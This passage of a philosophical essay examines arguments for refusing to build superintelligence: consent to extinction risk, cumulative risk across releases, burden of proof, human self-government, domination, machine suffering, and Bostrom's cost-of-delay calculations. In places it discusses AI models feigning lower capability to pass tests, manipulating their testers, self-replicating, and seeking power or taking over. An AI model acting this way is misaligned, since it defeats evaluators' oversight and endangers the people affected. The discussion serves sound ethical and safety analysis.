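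His estimate of the risk was therefore about equal to the highest risk he would accept for the sake of knowledge. That estimate may have changed since. In a later post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, and that the least he could do was update his views.

Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. But a Faust parameter describes only the gambles a person would accept for himself, not those he may impose on other people. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk in exchange for the secrets of the universe, while his neighbour might refuse even 0.1%. A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right not to be exposed to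 a risk should depend on her own attitude to risk. If so, nobody can set one acceptable level of risk for the whole world without finding out people's attitudes to risk.

### Thirty-five releases

Suppose everybody agreed that a 2% risk of human extinction was acceptable. Häggström warns against applying that limit to each AI model separately. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take another with GPT-6, and Anthropic and Google may do the same with their models. The chance of surviving two such releases is 0.98 times 0.98, or about 96%. After 35 releases it is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At a 1% risk per release, the chance of survival would fall below 50% after 69 releases.

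This assumes the risks are independent, so that each release carries a fresh 2% risk however well the earlier ones went, but they might not be. Suppose all 35 models share one method of alignment, and there is a 2% chance that the method has a fatal flaw that would show up in the first release. Then the total risk is only 2%, and surviving the first release means the others are safe. The total could also be well above 51%. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually push society past a critical threshold. If she is right to worry about the second kind, an early release could do little damage by itself but make a later one much more dangerous. Häggström's warning depends only on the weaker claim that a tolerable risk can become intolerable when many people take it many times.

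This is a problem for the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies whose likelihood of very serious harm is above some threshold. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, shows that what the principle recommends depends on how many decisions we consider together. Releasing one slightly better model adds very little risk and offers real benefits, so the principle probably permits it. But the whole series of releases adds a lot of risk, so the principle would probably recommend caution. The principle doesn't specify which to consider, and its threshold is too vague for anyone to identify the release that crosses it. Given how politicians have handled climate change, Vredenburgh doubts that they will consider the whole series.

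An obvious solution is to limit the total risk from the series. If the total over 35 releases must stay below 2%, each release can carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700. But someone would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies and stop any company that exceeded its share. A company that counted only its own releases would always think the total was well below the limit.

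### Is it wrong to drive to work?

Critics of a right not to be put at risk usually cite driving as a counterexample. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder finds such a right plausible at first glance, because if others may not harm me, it seems that they may not put me at risk of harm either. But almost everything we do in a technological society puts someone at risk, he argues, so an unqualified right would have absurd consequences. We should reject the first premise of the argument against superintelligence if it would also forbid driving a child to school.

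Limiting the right to high risks seems to solve this, since driving is much safer for bystanders than Russian roulette, but nobody knows where to put the limit. Nozick, whose moral constraints would otherwise suit the case for refusal, struggled to find a principled cut-off in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* reports that "no credible way to derive such a limit" exists, and adds that it would be implausible to set one without considering the benefits. This is a problem for the theory, but it matters little to the verdict on superintelligence if the risk really is 10%. We can tell that a risk that high is over the limit without knowing exactly where the limit is.

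Nozick considered letting people do risky things as long as they compensate anyone who gets hurt. This works tolerably well for cars, and it is why drivers buy insurance. It cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson excuses drivers differently. He thinks everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk, but that a fair system of risk-taking can override this right if it works to the advantage of each person at risk. Driving arguably passes this test, since pedestrians who put up with cars also ride in ambulances and buy food that came by lorry, and the same traffic laws apply to everyone. Superintelligence doesn't pass so far, because the companies largely set their own limits on the risk they may impose on everybody else, and no arrangement guarantees that a farmer in Malawi will share the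 gains. It could pass one day if governments set up such a system and the benefits were large enough for each person at risk.

John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) explains why imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if it never harms them. In his view, putting someone at risk takes away safe options. A pedestrian who dislikes traffic can keep to the pavement or move to a village, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence. On Oberdiek's account, building one would therefore be an unusually serious imposition even if the probability of death were modest.

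Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, rethinks risk rather than rights by considering how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. When a car kills a pedestrian, we look for an explanation, such as a drunk driver or failed brakes, but a revolver going off in Russian roulette needs no such explanation. If Häggström is right about the goals misaligned machines tend to have, a takeover by one would be more like the revolver. If Melanie Mitchell is right that a superintelligence is very unlikely not to care about human values, a takeover would be more like the failed brakes, and the right against risk might not apply. Smith's approach therefore removes the cut-off, but its result still depends on how such a machine would behave, which is disputed.

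People accept driving even though it exposes others to a small risk of death without their consent, which is a good reason to reject a right against all risk. But it gives us little reason to accept a large risk that no one can escape or compensate for.

### Who would have to agree

In medicine, consent works as a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that one patient with no medical training can block a treatment that many expert doctors recommend. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, any one of the world's eight billion people could stop it.

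Hansson thinks that informed consent doesn't transfer to large engineering projects. If everyone a project affects could veto it, hardly any project would go ahead, and most of those that made the world rich would have been blocked. If people don't get a veto, they can't opt out, so it is misleading to talk of informed consent. Häggström accepts this, and mentions plans to cool the planet by altering the atmosphere as perhaps the closest parallel to superintelligence in the literature. He asks instead for collective consent through democracy. That would take elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it, and he sees neither at present. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026) he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

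Others have made demands similar to Häggström's. Rost's *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026) reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition.

In the taxi, though, if you refuse and your two relatives vote to jump, it's hard to believe that their majority allows the driver to gamble with your life. Democracies do impose risks on people who lose the vote, for example when they decide where to put airports and nuclear power stations. But those people can usually move away, and an airport won't kill everyone. So a global majority would make building superintelligence much more legitimate than it would be now, but it wouldn't give each person what the first premise seems to promise.

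A stricter refuser could keep the veto but apply it only to projects that might kill everyone. This avoids most of Hansson's objection, because railways and power stations could still go ahead. But it would permanently ban any superintelligence that carries a serious risk, since somebody will always say no. Häggström himself thinks such a blanket prohibition is "a bit much". It would also let a single objector condemn everyone else to death if an asteroid were approaching and only a superintelligence could stop it.

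Aaronson is less impressed by the demand for consent. He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electricity, cars and the internet, with all the upheaval that followed. Nobody did, but printing couldn't have wiped out humanity by mistake, and societies had time to respond when cars turned out to be dangerous. He also asks, more persuasively, what right anyone has to take generative AI away now that people have it. A halt, too, would affect billions of people who haven't voted for it. The usual reply is that withholding a possible benefit is less serious than exposing someone to a risk of death. Most people accept this when they object more strongly to the taxi driver than to a driver who never turned up. Still, a refuser who cares about consent should want a vote on the halt as well.

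Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most direct challenge to this argument from a philosopher this year, though it doesn't discuss consent. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die anyway without much better medicine. According to Häggström, some of Bostrom's calculations favour launching at once even if the risk of doom is 95%. The surgery comparison makes the omission of consent worse, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the odds are excellent. Häggström also claims that ordinary people would be appalled by a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to a thousand. He offers no survey, and some people would surely take the deal, but if people disagree, there is more reason to ask them.

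### Who has to prove what

Many people deny the second premise, that the risk isn't very small. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. Aaronson leaned the other way when the Future of Life Institute asked for its six-month pause in 2023. He wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the story leading from a new model to the death of his children had too many gaps for him to fill in. He could just as easily imagine a story in which the same model saved the world, and he couldn't see why the first story was a thousand or a million times more likely.

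A refuser doesn't have to claim that superintelligence is more likely to kill people than to save them. If each outcome had a 5% chance, building it would still impose a serious risk of death on people who hadn't agreed to it. The two chances might cancel out for someone who only counts lives, but not for someone who thinks killing people is worse than failing to rescue them.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne put the burden on the optimists by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might prevent it. They identify four possible "survival stories". Technical obstacles might keep AI from becoming powerful enough, people might ban it, its goals might turn out to be harmless, or humans might oversee it well enough to stop every dangerous system. Vredenburgh welcomes this approach because it makes people who are confident of survival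 spell out what they're relying on. The exercise is useful, but the choice of starting point settles very little, because someone could just as well assume survival and ask for an account of each way humanity might be destroyed. The historical evidence doesn't settle the question either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

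If neither side can be confident, the decision should depend on which mistake is worse. Going extinct is worse than waiting too long, because a society that waits can still change its mind. Governments already keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it's safe, without having to prove that it's dangerous. The makers of a technology that might kill everyone should face at least as high a standard.

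Precaution also has drawbacks. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarizes an objection by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who suspects that people favour precaution because they hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they notice new dangers and overlook the benefits they give up. Aaronson's example is nuclear power. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but by making reactors ever more expensive they increased the use of fossil fuels. In his telling, the critics assumed that any reactor cheap enough to compete couldn't be safe enough yet, and a burden of proof applied that way amounts to a ban.

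Häggström doesn't think that AI developers' present tests are good enough to show that they meet a fair standard. Testers can't try every situation, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A clever model might also pretend to be less capable than it is, and in April 2025 OpenAI was still looking into how to test for that. And since people have to run a model to test it, a dangerously persuasive one could influence the testers themselves. Häggström concludes that the tests are largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. This goes too far, because we learn a lot when a model fails, though much less when a model capable of deception passes.

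More testing wouldn't solve the problem by itself. To be 95% sure that something fails less than once in a million trials, engineers need about three million trials without a failure, and they can't run those trials if a single failure could cause human extinction. Engineers would need a well-supported theory of why the system is safe, as they have for bridges.

Even good theories can be wrong. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them found this very unlikely, though their report, dated 1946, still calls further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which describes the model as probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and then asks for more research. Neither gamble ended in disaster, but that is weak evidence that they were safe,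 since a gamble with a 2% chance of disaster avoids it 98 times out of 100.

Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a non-expert, a dominant part of the risk may be that the experts are wrong. Suppose a company calculates that its system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than the company's figure. Outsiders who can't check the calculation are right to care more about the chance that it is wrong than about the risk it reports.

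### When the objection would lapse

The argument doesn't support refusing forever. The second premise would be false if developers could show that a superintelligence was about as dangerous as a new type of airliner, and the third would be false if the people at risk agreed to it. Either change would defeat the argument as numbered above, but Häggström wants both, because he thinks that even a superintelligence that killed nobody would transform society so thoroughly that the public should decide. On his view, refusal is right as long as the risk is high or consent is missing.

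The *Statement on Superintelligence* follows the same pattern, with scientific consensus to address the risk and public buy-in to address consent. Even people who expect the worst tend to leave open the possibility of building superintelligence later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) opens with a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Different techniques and a much better understanding of AI might change their answer. The agreement's title also refers only to preventing "premature" creation.

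*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) tries to answer part of this objection. Drawing on evolution, it questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive. If the danger comes from intelligence itself, and not from mistakes in how people build it, then solving alignment wouldn't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. But the paper's main evidence is humans, who haven't gone extinct. Even if the argument is right, it only makes the second premise harder to overcome, and people could still decide that the risk was worth taking.

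In practice, the refusal could last a very long time. Nobody has a theory of AI safety as reliable as the theory engineers use to build bridges, and nobody has ever held a world referendum. Until there is a good enough proof of safety or people consent in a fair enough vote, a government that accepts the argument has a principled reason to refuse, whether or not its rivals stop.

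## Moral objections that hold even if no one is killed

The argument from risk would be much weaker if engineers could prove that a superintelligence would never hurt anyone, but some people would still object to building one. They worry that a machine would run human affairs, that its owners would rule everyone else, or that the machine itself would suffer. Objections that better engineering or institutions could answer support refusing only until they are answered, while the rest support refusing permanently.

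### Being governed well by a machine

Paolo Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, argues that AI must remain "a tool" and never become "a master". Benanti is a Franciscan who teaches moral philosophy and advises the Vatican on AI. He finds it unacceptable to build uncontrollable systems, but also to delegate too many critical decisions to machines. The complaint about delegation could apply even to a machine that did exactly what people asked. It amounts to this argument:

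1. People ought to make the most important decisions about their common life themselves.
2. A superintelligence would end up making those decisions, even if it were obedient or kind.
3. So it is wrong to build one, even if its decisions would be excellent.

*Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a secular version of the case. Its author thinks that creating superintelligent agents would probably be "a kind of existential catastrophe" even if they were aligned, because a good future has to increase the autonomy of individuals and groups.

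The best support for the second premise comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors use very capable AI to make faster and better decisions. She gets such a system too. It achieves her goals by means she can't follow, and it also gives her consistently good advice about what her goals should be. Eventually her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". Nobody has deceived or forced her, and she can still say no, but her company would lose money if she did so while its competitors said yes.

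People already delegate many decisions. Central bankers set interest rates without asking voters, and passengers don't overrule the pilot. But a parliament can change a central bank's mandate, and outside economists can tell when the bank is doing badly. People might be unable to check a superintelligence's reasoning, and after a generation few might remember how to manage without it.

If most people wanted a machine to govern them, though, forbidding it would override the self-government that the argument is meant to protect. John Stuart Mill considered a similar case, people who sell themselves into slavery, and answered that freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up. That is a good argument against a permanent handover, which would also bind people who aren't born yet, but a poor one against a ten-year handover that voters could actually reverse.

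The argument is also weaker for someone who lives under a dictator, since she has no self-government to lose. A benevolent machine might be the best ruler she has ever had. But a superintelligence might stay in charge indefinitely, whereas dictators die and their regimes fall.

Benanti adds a religious reason. He writes that human intelligence has a "divine spark" and that it is a grave error to confuse data processing with wisdom. One reader replied beneath the essay that nobody knows what souls do, so we can't infer from a machine's lack of one how capable it could become. The argument from self-government is stronger without the claim about wisdom, because a wiser machine would overcome that objection. The objection to being governed by a machine has to be that the decisions wouldn't be ours, however wise they were.

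The Vatican's official teaching is milder, and closer to slowing AI development than to refusing it. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) from May 2026, includes a section titled "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". The pope says that regulation alone is insufficient and that the world must "disarm" AI, but that this "does not mean renouncing technology", according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'* reports that he wants politics to be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

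Benanti asks for more than pacing, but he too would allow superintelligence given scientific consensus and public consent, much the same conditions as the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets. His rule that AI must never be a master has no such conditions, so he can hold both positions only if a superintelligence could remain a tool.

Better engineering won't ensure that by itself, because the more reliable an adviser is, the more reason people have to defer to it. Institutions might do better. A constitution could reserve some decisions for humans and require officials to practise governing without the machine, as the US Navy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars. But a country that kept such rules might fall behind one that didn't, so the rules would have to bind every country.

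If rules could reliably preserve people's ability to stop relying on a superintelligence, the argument from self-government would support only a conditional refusal to build one. Aguirre accepts this. He thinks humanity might eventually choose to build more independent systems, provided that it decides deliberately and knows how to govern them. The argument would support a permanent refusal only if no such rules could last, or if relying on a machine's judgement were wrong even when people can stop. The first claim is plausible but unproven. The second would also condemn much of ordinary government, in which people rely on the judgement of officials they can remove.

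### Owning everyone else

A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still obey some people and not others. Leo XIV makes the related point, reported by OSV News, that a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people determine its morality.

The LessWrong essay that describes deploying AGI as an act of aggression develops this worry furthest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most mental work, but the essay is mainly about systems that quickly become far more capable. Its author sets aside the risk of losing control and considers how a working system would look to everyone who didn't own it. An ordinary army needs soldiers who trust their leaders and might mutiny, but the owner of an army of obedient machines could act without persuading anyone. The author compares the owner's advantage to that of a modern state dropped into the Bronze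 Age, and guesses that all the state's neighbours would speak its language within twenty years.

The author then imagines that you are about to press the button that launches such a system. First, all eight billion people on Earth walk past you one at a time. Each hears what the system will do and gets a gun, with permission to shoot you. The author doubts that you would survive the first hundred. The scenario illustrates that many people would see the launch as an attack, but it doesn't show that they would be right, because among eight billion people somebody would probably shoot even the inventor of a vaccine.

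A better argument starts from the old idea that a slave whose master never beats him is still not free, because the master could beat him at any time. Its first premise is that the owner of a superintelligence could do as he liked with everyone else, and nobody could stop him. The second is that putting people under such a power without their agreement wrongs them, even if the owner turns out to be generous. If both are true, building a superintelligence for such an owner is wrong even if it never harms anyone.

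The first premise assumes that one owner gets far ahead. A commenter on the essay thinks this unlikely, because if Google builds an AI that does only what Google wants, another company can sell one that does what its customers want. The author concedes that the essay assumed there would be few systems. Much depends on how quickly AI improves. If the leading system improves itself within weeks, competitors may never catch up, but if progress takes years, power could remain about as widely spread as it is now. Even then, people who own no superintelligence might be under the control of a dozen owners instead of one.

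Aguirre doubts the first premise for another reason. He thinks AGI will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Owners would hand over decisions, as the chief executive did, because they would lose too much by keeping them, and the system would have its own reasons to acquire power. The American government and the Chinese Communist Party would then both lose control of their countries.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, disagrees. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often cooperate or keep out of each other's way, so even an AI with the wrong goals would probably not subjugate humanity. But these patterns come from groups in which each side has some power over the other, so they would be less reassuring if people could no longer threaten a superintelligence.

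Aguirre thinks outsiders have reason to fear a superintelligence whether or not anyone controls it. If nobody does, it threatens everyone, and if somebody does, it threatens that person's adversaries, so outsiders don't have to know which is the case. Their reason for fear remains even if Aguirre is right that nobody who builds a superintelligence will get to rule the world with it, which seems to defeat the argument from domination.

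"Aggression" is still too strong a word for most AI development. A country that doubles its army alarms its neighbours without attacking them. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that we don't blame the Wright brothers for every bomb dropped from a plane. Most AI developers presumably hope to sell their systems, not to conquer anyone. The word fits much better if a developer plans to use the first superintelligence to stop everyone else from building one, as some people have proposed.

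Alignment could make domination worse, since a machine that obeys reliably is more useful to a tyrant. If engineers instead trained it to refuse tyrannical orders, the machine would decide which orders were tyrannical, and people would again be governed by it. Aguirre likewise says that systems that disobey explicit commands for our own good are not under control.

The remaining option is to find a better owner, such as a group of governments that must all approve important orders. Aguirre thinks that no existing institution could develop superintelligence "without inviting immediate attack", though he allows that people might create one that could, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The new institution would have to stop any member from seizing the system, and outsiders would need some way to restrain the institution itself. This is a difficult political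 problem, but people could in principle solve it. The argument from domination therefore supports refusing to build superintelligence until they do, but not necessarily afterwards.

### What the makers might do to the machine

The philosopher Sander Beckers aims his argument in *AAAI* at people who already believe that superintelligence is possible and that an AI could be conscious. It runs roughly as follows:

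1. If superintelligence is possible, a machine can have a human mental quality, namely intelligence, to a degree far beyond any human's.
2. If a machine can also suffer, we have no reason to think that its suffering would stop at the human level when its intelligence doesn't.
3. So a conscious AI could suffer far more than any human can.
4. Humanity can be certain of avoiding this by never trying to build a conscious AI.
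5. No good enough reason exists to take the risk.
6. So humanity should not try to build one.

Extreme suffering may even be easier to produce than extreme intelligence, because torturing two identical machines causes more suffering than torturing one, even though two aren't necessarily cleverer than one. A fast machine could also go through years of experience in a few seconds. In one of Beckers's examples, developers want an AI to care about people, so they make it feel any suffering it observes. The AI then consults every recording of human misery before each decision, a million times a second.

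The fifth step builds on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that we shouldn't even risk creating artificial suffering without good reasons. Beckers considers three possible reasons for taking the risk. The first is that everything we do risks terrible suffering in the distant future. He replies that we can rule out AI suffering by not building a conscious AI, whereas ruling out human suffering would require us to stop having children. The second is that an AI could feel extreme pleasure instead. He asks us to imagine a button that is equally likely to break one stranger's leg or heal another's broken leg. Most of us wouldn't press it, because causing pain seems worse than causing an equal amount of pleasure seems good. The third is that conscious AI could benefit humans. He answers that people may be able to flourish just as well without it, and that a machine's pain should count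 as much as ours.

Beckers admits that a strict utilitarian, who weighs pleasure and pain equally, could reject the reply about the button. His argument also relies on the possibility of a vast harm, so it is open to the same objection as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to repay you with magic. An estimate of the harm's probability would make the argument more convincing.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad think it would be unreasonable to give a computer emulation of a human brain less than a 1% chance of having interests comparable to ours. They point out that a 1% risk is far more than we let airlines or drinks companies impose on people.

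The Vatican would reject the whole argument. The pope writes that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" (quoted in Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*), and Benanti doubts that computation could ever produce experience. Many specialists disagree. Bradley and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67% thought that machines could be conscious. Specialists can be wrong, but their views make it hard to justify near certainty that no machine will ever suffer.

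A stronger objection to the case for refusal is that a superintelligence might not need to be conscious. Aguirre notes that even an AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence doesn't clearly require sentience. If so, Beckers's conclusion forbids conscious AI but not superintelligence in general. But the builders of a superintelligence might not know whether it was conscious. Nobody has a reliable theory of which physical systems can suffer, and an AI's own reports are poor evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from humans.

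### Emma

Bradley and Saad argue that making a conscious AI safe could itself be mistreatment. In their fictional example, a company called OpenMind makes an emulation named Emma in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind aligns her with familiar safety methods, and Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this probably wrongs her. These include destroying, deceiving and brainwashing her, making her suffer, confining her, and working her without fair pay.

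The first objection is to the destruction of early versions of Emma. OpenMind creates and deletes many before it gets one it wants to sell, and each may be a separate person. An unaligned Emma might be dangerous, but self-defence can't justify deleting the many versions that are too confused to threaten anyone. Deleting the more capable ones is like assassinating innocent scientists because their knowledge could cause a catastrophe. OpenMind also created the danger itself. Keeping backups wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would accumulate stored persons whom it might eventually delete.

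Emma is clever enough to behave well until OpenMind releases her, so it is hard to test her without deceiving her. The company makes her believe she has already escaped, offers her fake opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies, and then erases her memory. We sometimes forgive a lie meant to help the person who hears it, but these lies mainly serve OpenMind and its customers.

When Emma starts to think that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. It also induces fear or stress whenever she has an unwelcome thought, until she stops having it. That is brainwashing, and her eventual contentment doesn't excuse it. Some philosophers suggest designing a mind that wants to serve from the start. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe that is overjoyed to dive into the Sun for science. But OpenMind can only instil Emma's values through the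 long training that wrongs her, and she can't consent to that training in advance because the training produces her consent.

Parents also shape their children's values and keep toddlers behind gates, as OpenMind might reply, but good parents do this largely for the child's sake and expect the child to question them one day. OpenMind trains Emma to avoid thinking about her own values. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's point that benefiting someone doesn't entitle you to harm her, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. The same answer applies if OpenMind could compensate Emma with a great deal of pleasure.

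The same problems would arise for a conscious successor to today's language models. We would have more reason to doubt that it was conscious, but its mind might be so unlike ours that we couldn't recognize what hurt it. Bradley and Saad therefore add the further challenge of showing that the developers haven't overlooked some other serious wrong.

### When a conscious machine would be acceptable

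None of these philosophers claims the problem is unsolvable. Beckers would withdraw his conclusion if someone found a method certain to avoid extreme suffering, but that certainty may never come, because a single undetected bug could cause such suffering. In 2021 Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Bradley and Saad suggest a possible moratorium on AI more advanced than today's, except for narrower tools, until there is an adequate plan for both aligning AI systems and treating them ethically. More modestly, they propose taxing the mistreatment of AI systems that may have interests and giving those systems legal protections.

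The argument from machine suffering supports a conditional refusal. Engineers could answer it if they had a well-tested theory of consciousness and built a superintelligence that, by that theory, felt nothing. Institutions could help by keeping companies from building any other kind.

It's harder to see what would make a conscious superintelligence acceptable to someone who also cares about human self-government. Benanti wants AI systems to remain servants without rights, which one of his readers called eternal slavery. If people freed the machine instead, they would govern themselves only as long as it let them. Engineers could try to make it enjoy serving us, but that might require brainwashing it. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong either to enslave such a machine or to live at its mercy has a reason never to build one, even if it would never hurt anybody. This is the best of these arguments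 for a permanent refusal, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that isn't conscious.

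## What refusal would cost

Never building superintelligence would mean giving up whatever it could have done for people. About 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of around 8.2 billion, according to the updated figures in Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), *How many people die and how many are born each year?* A machine far better at medicine than any doctor might have saved most of them. It might also end poverty and protect humanity from other disasters. Persuasion points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help to design a universal vaccine, so banning such an AI might deprive us of the vaccine.

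### The price of a year

Suppose a government could delay superintelligence by one year. To be as fair as possible to the case against delay, assume a safe superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it launched, and an unsafe one would kill everyone. Assume too that every life counts equally, regardless of age, and leave out people who don't exist yet.

The delay then leads to 63 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and the delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.77 percentage points. Using the 2024 figure of 62.4 million deaths from Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lowers that threshold to 0.76. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe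 anyway.

If the risk is 10% now, a year of safety work would have to bring it down to about 9.2%. That seems a modest target, although nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to know whether they have hit it. Other assumptions give other targets:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that repays one year's delay |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.77 points |
| People who die during the delay lose 20 years each, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.38 points |
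| Superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten | 0.08 points |
| Superintelligence would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.87 points |

The 20 and 40 years are illustrative round numbers, but the people who die in any given year are mostly older than average, and this will be increasingly true. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or over, up from 17% in 1995. Counting life-years this way works badly if the machine ends ageing, because the 90-year-old and the baby would then both lose centuries by missing it, and the answer would return to 0.77.

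Slow clinical trials make little difference to the cost of delaying superintelligence. Even if its cures took ten years to reach everybody, a year's delay would still push the end of death back by a year. The cost depends on how many deaths superintelligence would eventually prevent.

The answer changes if the delay is permanent. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is 10%, a delay can save at most 820 million expected lives, about as many people as die in 13 years at the present rate. If the risk is 1%, the limit is about 16 months of deaths. On these assumptions, any longer delay loses more lives than it could save, and refusing forever makes sense only if superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone, because without it everyone alive today will still die of something else.

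### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper with the surgery comparison, Bostrom makes this calculation in much more detail. He also considers only people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever

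(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

Life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show how unevenly the years are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would therefore pass the test, since the average would be 56 years, but hardly anyone would compare such a launch to surgery.

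But few people would launch at a 97% risk if they could wait for a lower one, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In this version, people die at a constant rate until the launch, while safety work reduces the risk by the same fraction every year. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which that risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it's best to launch immediately. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. For a 50% risk it gives about nine years.

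Under Bostrom's formula, a long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. A long wait is unnecessary if the work goes very fast and achieves little if it goes very slowly. Never launching is best only when the risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it. He finds that the best wait is usually longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value each extra year of life less than the one before. It is shorter if they expect life to be much better after the launch.

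In a more realistic version, researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to test, so Bostrom suggests building one quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is poor advice if the system could be dangerous during testing.

The short waits also depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, because that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, and only about 0.77% of the population dies each year. With that rate in the same formula, the best wait for a 20% risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. The real wait would be somewhat shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still many times longer than eight months.

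Some people can't wait eleven years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think we should, strengthens the case for hurrying. This is an uncomfortable argument for someone healthy in a rich country who favors refusal. It assumes that the poor would share in the benefits and that nobody would end up worse off than dead. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter fears that powerful people would align the machines to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude. Another replies that masters would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines did everything better, though sadists might keep them anyway.

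Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in the same discussion that Bostrom lets a social planner decide when to build superintelligence without regard for what people want. He says people want their children to live and the world to go on, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that people have these wishes, and says he would defend his focus on existing people only as one part of a more plausible view, not as the correct view.

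### Astronomical waste

That focus surprised many readers, because Bostrom is best known for arguments about people who don't exist yet. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to work out what humanity loses by settling space later than it could:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time.
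3. So each century of delay means that about 10²³ people never live. That is more than ten trillion for every second.
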